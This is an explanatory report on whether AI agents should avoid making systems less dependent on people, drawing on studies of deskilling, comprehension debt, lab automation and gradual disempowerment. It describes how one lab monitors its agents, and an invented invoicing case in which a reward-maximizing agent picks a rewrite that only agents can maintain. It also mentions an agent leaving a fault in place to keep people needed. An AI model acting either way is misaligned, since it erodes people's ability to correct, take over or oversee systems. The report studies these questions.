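# Should AI agents avoid making systems depend less on people?

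## What it means for a system to depend on people

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps with little direction. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to maintain software, run business processes and do research. Sometimes an agent leaves a system working better than before, but no person understands the new system or could take it over. AI safety researchers call a change that an agent causes and nobody asked for a "side effect", and they have worked for a decade on ways to make agents avoid harmful ones. Whether reducing a system's need for people is a harmful side effect is an open question, partly because "needing people" can mean several things.

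### Dependence, reliance and unaided ability

A system depends on people to the degree that it would stop running, or could not be changed, without people who understand it. For example, a payroll program depends heavily on people if it crashes every month and one long-serving employee knows how to restart it. Reliance on AI is the reverse, the degree to which people cannot do the work without AI.

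A system's dependence on people and people's reliance on AI often change together, which makes them easy to confuse. If an agent takes over the payroll program, the program immediately depends less on the employee, who then comes to rely more on AI as she forgets the restart procedure. But either can change alone. The agent might fix the crash permanently in code the employee can easily read, which would make the program less dependent on her without making her more reliant on the agent. Or a tax office might still depend on officials who know the law to decide every hard case, even though they can no longer draft a ruling without AI.

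Unaided ability is how well people could understand, correct or run a system if the agent went away. It can stay high even when the system depends little on people. For example, an airliner on autopilot needs little from its crew for most of a long flight, but the crew can still fly it by hand. This ability may not last, however. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they would need in an emergency. Studies of skill loss among AI users suggest that this applies to agents too.

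### Four meanings of "human involvement"

People usually respond to worries about autonomous agents by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's outputs and to reverse or disregard them. A company can keep people involved in some sense while giving them almost none of these abilities. "Involvement" may mean that a person approves the agent's work, understands it, or can correct it or take it over. It may also mean that the institution needs people to function.

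Approval is the least demanding way for a system to depend on people. Many agents request permission at intervals while they work, and users who get many requests stop paying close attention to them, a habit known as "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. The agent would have waited without approval in these cases, but the approvals are poor evidence that anyone knew what the code did.

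A person who understands a system can explain why it behaves as it does and predict how a change would affect it. But this understanding is of limited use if the person can't act on it. An engineer may see an agent's mistake but lack the permissions to fix it, or may see the mistake too late because agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them.

People need both knowledge and means to correct a system or take it over. Mitchell and colleagues treat solid knowledge of the field as a prerequisite for intervening in a running process and for taking over when automation fails. A stop button does not supply that knowledge, so someone who can halt an invoicing program but not repair it can do little more than stop the invoices from going out.

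Whether an institution needs people depends more on how it is organized than on anyone's skill. A firm that cannot function without its engineers has a reason to pay them, train their successors and listen to their objections. It may lose that reason even if the engineers still understand everything. A legal requirement for signatures may also keep people indispensable even if they understand very little. Some writers fear that people will slowly lose influence as institutions come to need them less, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

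Dependence on people, as defined above, is closest to the institution's need for them. Unaided ability covers both understanding and the capacity to correct or take over. Approval guarantees neither, although it is the easiest of the four to arrange and document.

### How much of the work agents do in 2026

The AI developer Anthropic stated in its October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). Over the three months to the end of September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly "direct and review" the work instead of writing code line by line.

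The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a bundle of edits, and it doesn't give a figure for how much of Claude's code goes into use without people changing it. So the 90% is a rough guide to who writes the code. The 45-fold increase is more informative about how well engineers understand it. They can read code faster than they can write it, but probably not fast enough to know 45 days' worth as well as they used to know one day's worth they had written themselves.

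Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. In February the share had been under 1%. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains.

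To reach the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, so the 26% is Claude's assessment of its own role.

The same post's figures on oversight show how small the human share of checking can become at this scale. About 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screened every action before it took effect, making more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one action in 47,000. A second system examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those go to a human reviewer, according to IT之家. Staff also see agents'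 work while directing it, so people look at far more than 50 transcripts, but other software now does most of the approving at Anthropic.

Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that the company tracks these numbers because laboratories that use AI to build stronger AI could end up with people who fail to grasp how dangerous the result is. None of the published numbers measures that directly. They record who does the work, and Claude's share could be high whether engineers know the code thoroughly or have lost track of it. The numbers do show that agents now write enough of a large company's software for their choices to determine what its engineers will have to understand later. The practice is also spreading well beyond AI laboratories. Anthropic reported that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing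 code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Side effects

The idea of a side effect comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a score, called the reward. The reward is a number that rates how good a result was. The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do to change it. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no influence on which policy training favors.

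Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed side effects as one of five research problems for the field. In their example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues attributed the problem to objectives that cover only one aspect of a large environment. Such an objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects", so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on its task. They expected side effects to be bad on average, since the current state of the world tends to reflect what people want. One of the remedies they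 sketched was an impact penalty, which lowers the agent's reward as its effect on the world grows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for agents, included the same problem but emphasized effects that are hard or impossible to reverse.

This report defines a side effect neutrally, as a change an agent causes that its stated objective neither asks for nor rules out. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, study only negative side effects, which they define as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Adopting their definition here would prejudge the question, because people disagree about whether it is bad for a system to need them less. Amodei and colleagues wrote that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A company that pays three engineers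 to maintain one program, for example, may be glad if an agent makes the program need less of their work.

An agent with the right goal can also cause side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds.

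Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by several properties, some of which help describe the loss of human understanding. The loss is often avoidable, since most jobs can be done in more than one way. It is partly reversible, because people can relearn a system, though this gets harder once the old version and the people who wrote it are gone. It does not stop the agent from completing its task, and such side effects are typically hard to identify at design time. The most serious problem is probably that the loss is hard for the agent to observe. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that a robot may detect a scratch it made on a wall but have no information that anyone minds. Engineers' understanding of a program is not stored in the program's files, so an agent that rewrites those files may not even detect the loss.

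### The invoicing case

An invented example, with invented numbers, illustrates these terms. Three engineers understand a company's invoicing system. The system fails too often, so the company asks an agent to reduce the failures. The agent can do nothing (N), repair the existing code (A), rewrite the system in a form that only agents can maintain (B), or rewrite the system and also write documentation and run practice sessions for the engineers (C).

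The task reward depends only on how well the agent does the job it was given. Three more jobs are likely to come up later: restoring service after an outage, changing a tax rule and exporting the records. For each one, the table shows the agent's ability and the engineers' unaided ability as a number from 0 to 1, which can be read as a rough chance of success.

| Option | Task reward | Agent: restore service | Agent: change tax rule | Agent: export records | Engineers unaided: restore service | Engineers unaided: change tax rule | Engineers unaided: export records |
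|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A: repair the code | 6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B: rewrite for agents only | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C: rewrite with documentation and practice | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximizes task reward chooses B, which scores one point more than C but lowers the engineers' chance of restoring service without help from 0.8 to 0.1. The objective includes no rule against this. A manager might well approve it too, because the failures have stopped, the tests pass, and the manager has been involved throughout. People would notice the loss only if an outage occurred while no agent was available.

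Option A leaves the engineers as capable as they were but earns four points less reward than B. Option C gives up less reward, but even with documentation and practice, the engineers are slightly worse at restoring service and changing a tax rule on the new system than on the old one. The company would also have to keep paying for skills it seldom uses.

B and C have the same entries in the agent's columns. After either rewrite, agents could handle the later jobs without the engineers, so the system depends equally little on people, and only the engineers' unaided ability differs. An agent instructed to keep the system dependent on people would have as much reason to reject C as B. If it were instructed to protect the engineers' unaided ability instead, it could choose C and give up one point of reward.

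## What happens to people's understanding when agents do the work

The invoicing example, in which engineers lost an ability, was invented, but designers of factories and cockpits have worried about real losses of this kind for decades. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how the irony mentioned earlier comes about in industrial plants that run automatically until something goes wrong and a human operator has to take over.

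An operator who oversees an automated system has two jobs, watching the system and stepping in when it fails, and both take practice. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may overshoot, and then can't easily tell whether odd readings come from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge fades as well, because people best remember what they use often, and they come to understand a process mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, and the problem is probably harder than usual.

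Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where little happens. Operators must then judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though companies install it because it makes better decisions than they do.

Some of the harm appears a generation later. Former manual operators oversaw the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge warned that their successors would lack the skills those plants relied on. Bainbridge's remedies include simulator practice and a short period of manual control in every shift. If people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge wrote, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, "even when this may not be the most efficient method technically". An agent that chose a slightly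 worse design because engineers could understand it would be following this advice.

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators but did not run an experiment. Even so, Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* credits the argument with anticipating problems that later contributed to accidents.

### Three kinds of loss

An engineer may be unable to take over from an agent because she has lost a skill or never learned it. She may also have every skill the job requires but not understand this particular system, because an agent wrote it and nobody followed what it did.

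These losses need different remedies. Practice can restore a faded skill, and teaching can supply a missing one. If nobody understands a system, someone has to study it, and may find no record of why it works as it does. The losses also happen at different speeds. Skills usually fade over months or years, but an agent can rewrite a program in an afternoon and leave a team of skilled engineers with code that none of them has read. Agents have the most direct control over this loss of knowledge about a system, since they choose what to write and how to explain it, but researchers have studied it less than the other two.

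### Skills that fade

The best-known measurement of a fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a relative drop of about a fifth. The study was not randomized, so a change in the mix of patients or the time of year might explain some of the drop.

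In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters. Among experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the software and fell back to 36.3% afterward, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the result for this group is uncertain.

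Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. That is reassuring about doctors' long-term skill but less so about emergencies, because an outage happens while people are used to having AI. The software in these studies only marked spots on a screen, and the doctors still did the examinations themselves. An agent that does the whole job takes away more practice, so skills might fade faster.

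A widely discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is weaker evidence. They had 54 people write essays while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool for reflecting on AI use, people who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects persisted when they later wrote without ChatGPT, but only 18 people took part in that last session, as Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) note in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticized the small sample, the EEG analysis, inconsistencies in the reported results and the difficulty of reproducing them. Even if the EEG results hold up, weaker connectivity during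 a task does not mean a person has become worse at it. The poor recall matters more here because it suggests that people may not know what is in work they have just handed in.

### Skills that people never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment on whether AI help keeps people from learning. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

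The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when an agent's work fails. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes on questions to the assistant.

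Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Four who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24% and were the slowest. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more able. Still, the two who asked follow-up questions took only about four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, which is little extra time if the questions caused their higher scores.

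The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more time on the job. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning more, since people who use agents spend less time working out what to ask. Their early trials suggest that telling people to practice without AI may not work well. In two of them, 25% to 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, some after explicit warnings.

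*PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million exercises on a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Other changes in those years may have contributed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI but equal or lower ability afterward, depending on how people use it. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments are too small to settle that and companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, don't measure what any of them can do alone.

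### Systems that nobody knows

Software researchers call the third loss "comprehension debt" or "cognitive debt". A team saves time by accepting code it doesn't understand, but has a harder time repairing or changing it later. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis and colleagues, 2026) reviews what practitioners have written about the problem and defines the debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires.

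Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment with an agent, reported in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own programs without access to the full code.

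The agent group finished the game faster and more accurately but knew much less about it. For some questions, students saw two pieces of code that did the same thing and had to pick the one in their program. The agent group was right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the chatbot group was right 96% of the time. When asked what a piece of their code was for, the agent group scored 63% and the chatbot group 86%. Both groups scored about 75% at predicting what would happen if a given line changed. The groups had scored about the same on a web programming test beforehand, so the agent group's lower scores were not due to weaker programming skills.

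Balepur and colleagues then took the agent away and gave the students 20 minutes to add features to their games. The two groups did about equally well. The agent had left its users with better code to start from, which roughly made up for their weaker understanding. How well people can work without an agent therefore depends on the state of the system as well as their knowledge of it, and an agent that writes good code may preserve some of that ability even if nobody has read the code closely. But the students were extending a small, new program. In a large system with years of special cases, good structure might not make up for as much lost understanding.

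Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's changes file by file understood their programs better than those who let changes through automatically, although they were also somewhat better programmers to begin with. On average, they still knew their programs less well than students who had written their own code. Students whose programs were longer and had more comments understood them less well. This comparison involved only 27 people and can't show what caused the difference, but it gives reason to doubt that an agent can preserve understanding just by explaining its code. One student said the comments made it easy to see where to add a feature, but that the program as a whole was still hard to understand without having reviewed it.

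Oertel and colleagues found a smaller loss with chat assistants. Their 35 participants wrote one short Java program themselves, wrote another with a chatbot and only read the description of a third. The researchers then put errors into all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

| Program | Share of errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
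| Written with a chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Oertel and colleagues found that people who had worked with a chatbot knew their code less well than if they had written it alone, but far better than a stranger would. They saved about ten minutes of programming, but spent half a minute longer searching and missed a few more errors. That seems worthwhile for small programs, but the study tested people only on short programs, minutes after they had written them. Participants also did worse if they had copied more of the chatbot's code and pasted more of the task description into their requests, and agents make that way of working normal.

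Interviews give a better idea of what happens in real workplaces. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. One developer, who described their grasp of agent-written code as "very surface level", had to spend "quite a bit of time" understanding the code before making a trivial change, such as to a font size. Others had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might also have changed other parts of the program. Most of the developers rarely watched an agent while it worked.

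Some of the developers interviewed made a deliberate effort to keep understanding their code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues making decisions in meetings relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Developers may now have fewer mistakes to find, but they also have less reason to read the code. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 12 of 21 experienced users named losing their own understanding of the code as a leading concern.

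The evidence so far concerns individuals, but a team loses its understanding of a system only when none of its members understand it. There is little evidence on whole teams. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, studied diaries that students kept during group projects. Some teams added AI-written code that they couldn't explain, and got stuck when they had to modify it. Professionals interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said they knowingly accepted code before they understood it, because it worked and they didn't want to slow down.

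Knowledge may also be resting on fewer people, though the evidence for this is indirect. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) looked at software projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. Less experienced contributors produced more code, and it needed more rework. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code than before and wrote 19% less of their own. If people come to know code by writing it, the experts on these projects may understand the code less well than they did. This is a guess, because the study measured output and not understanding.

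None of these researchers tested whether anyone on a team could still run or repair a working system that agents had maintained for months. Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies that measure what individuals and teams understand. So far, there is good evidence that people who delegate a program to an agent know it less well immediately afterward, but the evidence that whole teams stop understanding a system is only anecdotal.

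### Whether people adapt

One response is that people have always given up old skills and knowledge as their tools improved. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed professionals from calculations to concentrate on better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Long before AI, teams also lost track of how their programs worked. A practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues calls cognitive debt "a human problem that AI amplifies". Storey (2026) notes in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that software development has never required any one person to understand an entire system.

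*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who now put most of their effort into planning, before an agent writes any code. They ask several agents for plans and use the disagreements to find weak assumptions. A developer who works this way may know a program's purpose and structure well without knowing its individual lines, and that could be enough for many later changes. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly says that students can delegate a lot and still understand the result if they test, explain and maintain it. The paper adds that one critical component that nobody can understand may do more harm than a lot of ordinary AI use.

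But Storey also says that a team as a whole must understand enough to change its system safely. Its members can divide up this knowledge only if somebody knows each important part. An engineer can ask a colleague about a part they don't know, but if the whole team relies on an agent's knowledge, there may be nobody to ask once the agent is gone.

Bainbridge's warning about later generations applies here too. Thirteen of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had at least seven years of programming experience, and they presumably learned much of what they use to supervise agents by writing code themselves. Balepur and colleagues found that students with stronger programming skills understood their programs better, with or without an agent. But when students used the agent, weaker programmers handed in work as accurate as stronger programmers did, so an employer who looked only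 at the finished programs couldn't tell which students could take over from the agent.

People can also adapt by leaving maintenance to the agents. Some of the professionals in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* already give the AI any bug they find in code they don't understand. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan (2026) tested how well agents cope with their own earlier work. Each agent did the same maintenance task twice, once on code with the human developers' previous changes and once on code with its own. Over 1,996 pairs, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own changes, mainly because their earlier work had left some tests failing, not because their code was harder to maintain. So agents can mostly maintain what they have written, though somewhat less reliably, and a company might never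 notice that its engineers no longer can. Pan's experiment does not show how the engineers would do if the agents were unavailable.

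## Whether an agent should avoid reducing dependence on people

There are three main arguments that a company should care whether its engineers can still maintain its agents' work, even if the agents can maintain it themselves. They concern mistakes that only people can correct, knowledge that takes a long time to rebuild, and the influence people have because institutions need them. Each gives an agent some reason to hesitate before making a system less dependent on people, but they don't all support the same behavior.

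### Mistakes that people have to correct

The argument from correction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents will sometimes build systems that do the wrong thing, and no agent will notice or manage to fix it.
2. In those cases, only people who understand the system can correct it.
3. An agent that makes a system less dependent on people usually leaves fewer people who understand it.
4. The agent therefore makes some future mistakes harder to correct, which is a reason against the change.

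One objection is that another agent could make the correction. Agents can already maintain most of what earlier agents wrote, and a company could use a second agent from a different developer to check the first.

But a second checker only helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) imagines hospitals in which AI becomes the standard way to read scans. Junior radiologists learn from scans that the AI has marked, while senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The doctors confirm the AI's findings, and the AI learns from their confirmations. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows that people are only useful as checkers while they know something they didn't learn from the AI.

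People also make the final judgment about some mistakes. An invoicing system may apply a discount exactly as instructed when the instruction itself was wrong. To notice the mistake, someone has to know what the company wanted and understand the system well enough to see that it does something else.

The third premise is the weakest. In the invoicing example, the argument from correction counts strongly against option B, the rewrite for agents only, but barely against option C, the rewrite with documentation and practice. Option C leaves the engineers almost as able to step in as before.

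### Knowledge that is slow to rebuild

People may need far longer to learn a new program than an agent needs to write it. Trivedi and colleagues describe a more general mismatch, in which organizations can use AI to make changes in days that once took months, while new skills, routines and laws still take weeks, months or years to develop. It makes sense to give up some benefit to avoid a loss that is hard to undo when nobody knows whether people will need what they would lose. So an agent should give more weight to a loss of understanding than to a change that someone could quickly reverse.

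Relearning may be quicker than this suggests. The Norwegian doctors in the colonoscopy study showed no lasting loss of skill, and an agent that wrote a program could also teach people how the program works. But the agent can't teach anyone if an outage has taken it offline. And while a working engineer can refresh a faded skill fairly quickly, a company that let its whole team go would first have to hire a new team.

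A rough calculation shows how much the loss should count. Suppose the invoicing system has a probability *p* of failing when no agent is available, and the company would lose *K* points, on the same scale as the task reward, if the engineers couldn't restore it. Their chance of restoring it is 0.7 under C and 0.1 under B, so choosing B adds 0.6 × *p* × *K* to the expected loss. B earns one point more than C, so it is better only if 0.6 × *p* × *K* is less than 1. If the company would lose 100 points from a failed recovery, B is worse whenever *p* is above 1/60.

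*K* is larger when people take longer to relearn the system. A failed recovery would do little harm if the engineers could learn the new system in an hour, but if they needed three months, the company might miss a quarter's invoices. For a prototype that someone will throw away next week, *K* is close to zero, and the agent has no reason to worry about who understands it.

### Institutions that need people

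The argument from need is about power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
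3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. The systems then drift away from what people want, and drift in one makes the others worse. A rich company can use its money to change the law, for example, and then use the law to get richer.
5. Enough drift would leave people permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps even unable to feed themselves.

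None of these steps requires an AI to seek power. The most detailed criticism is in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit replied to it in the comments.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending steers what firms produce. If AI did the work for less, most people would lose their wages and much of their say over what gets made. The critic accepts that wages would disappear but says people would still own the capital. If AIs earned nothing, all income would go to human owners, and if AIs did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half of that income and give it to people. Kulveit replies that the state has to enforce both property and taxes, so people's income would depend even more on a state that no longer needed their work. The critic counters that property already depends completely on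 the state. It does, but most people today can also live on their wages. The critic also grants that only a small fraction of people own significant capital, so the objection applies much better to owners than to everyone else.

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would lose much of that reason, as some states funded by oil have. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper on wages and automation, offers the counterexample of Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, schools and army. Its example shows that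 good institutions can survive a large unearned income, but it doesn't show that they can survive when the state no longer needs people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a corporate form for AI agents, includes the simpler answer that the gains from automation will go to someone, and people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit doubts that such formal power will continue to mean real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king now has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which is closer to a violent AI takeover than to a gradual loss. The example shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but it is poor evidence that the power disappears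 unnoticed.

Officials may also give up power without meaning to. If software decides in seconds, a department that waits for people to deliberate looks slow and expensive. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions that see human judgment as a costly bottleneck will rationally remove it.

The argument about culture is that, in the past, a group whose beliefs made its members unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out or change its beliefs. If AI did the work, harmful ideas could spread without this check, and AIs would also produce most of what people read and watch. The critic thinks people would still control demand as long as they had money, and would copy those who were visibly doing well. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want, and gave the example of anonymous accounts with almost no money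 that influence the opinions of very rich people. The critic replied that people would own the AIs that produce culture. That would help if the owners wanted their audiences to flourish, but many media companies already earn more by keeping people watching.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not prevent any of this. In the comments, Kulveit asked whom a government's AIs would serve. If they served the state as an institution, officials would be approving decisions they had no real part in, and if they served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship.

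Giving each person a loyal AI might not be enough either. According to *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, companies and governments would have better ones. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it, because the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap personal assistant would probably lose to the most powerful AI the company could buy. A company's AIs could also coordinate more easily than millions of assistants whose owners want different things. One commenter suggested that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. That would be fairer, but it relies on a government that wants to keep its citizens powerful.

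The critic thinks these pressures would more likely leave a few people in control than nobody. The critic guesses that, if developers solve alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Whether a few people or nobody stays in control matters a great deal for forecasts but less for deciding what an agent should avoid, since in either future most people lose influence because nobody with power needs them.

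A more serious problem for the argument is that people can be needed and still be treated badly. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that the whole framework assumes institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. History gives reason to doubt this, since slave plantations depended entirely on the people they enslaved and still abused them. Being needed gives people influence only if they can safely refuse to cooperate, as engineers can by resigning but enslaved people could not. So the argument is strongest where people are free to organize, quit and vote. There, they would plausibly lose influence if their work were no longer needed.

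### Drudgery and make-work

Dependence on people is often just a drawback. If only one employee can restart the payroll program, she has to answer her phone on holiday, and everyone else's pay depends on her health. Automation is meant to remove problems like this, so an agent that preserved them would be doing its job badly.

Many people would also be happy to have less work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their job if they received their current salary as a guaranteed income. But a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it, and this share was about the same among low, middle and high earners. Only 26% valued their job mainly for the pay. The rest cared most about the work itself, their colleagues or their status, which a guaranteed income would not replace. Still, the survey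 measured attachment to a job, not to being indispensable. Someone who enjoys working with colleagues may be glad that the office can manage without them for a week.

An agent that tried to keep people necessary as an end in itself might, for example, leave a fault in the invoicing system because only the engineers know how to fix it. That would keep the engineers necessary, but it would amount to sabotage. Supporters of keeping people necessary can answer that the alternative looks worse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems might one day give out resources to people according to what the systems think is worth rewarding. AIs would then be like parents who provide for their children and decide how to reward them. People might live comfortably in such a world but have little say in it.

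Make-work would not solve this problem, though. The engineers have influence because the company would suffer without them. If the company could remove the fault whenever it liked, it would be keeping them on out of kindness or because of a rule, and they would have no more bargaining power than if it paid them to stay home.

### Proof as a substitute for understanding

People already rely on many things they don't understand, such as medicines, bridges and phones. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) notes that even mathematicians can't personally check every result they use. But in most of these cases somebody does understand, and others can ask them. It is harder to say whether people could safely use a system that nobody understood, if a computer had checked that it was correct.

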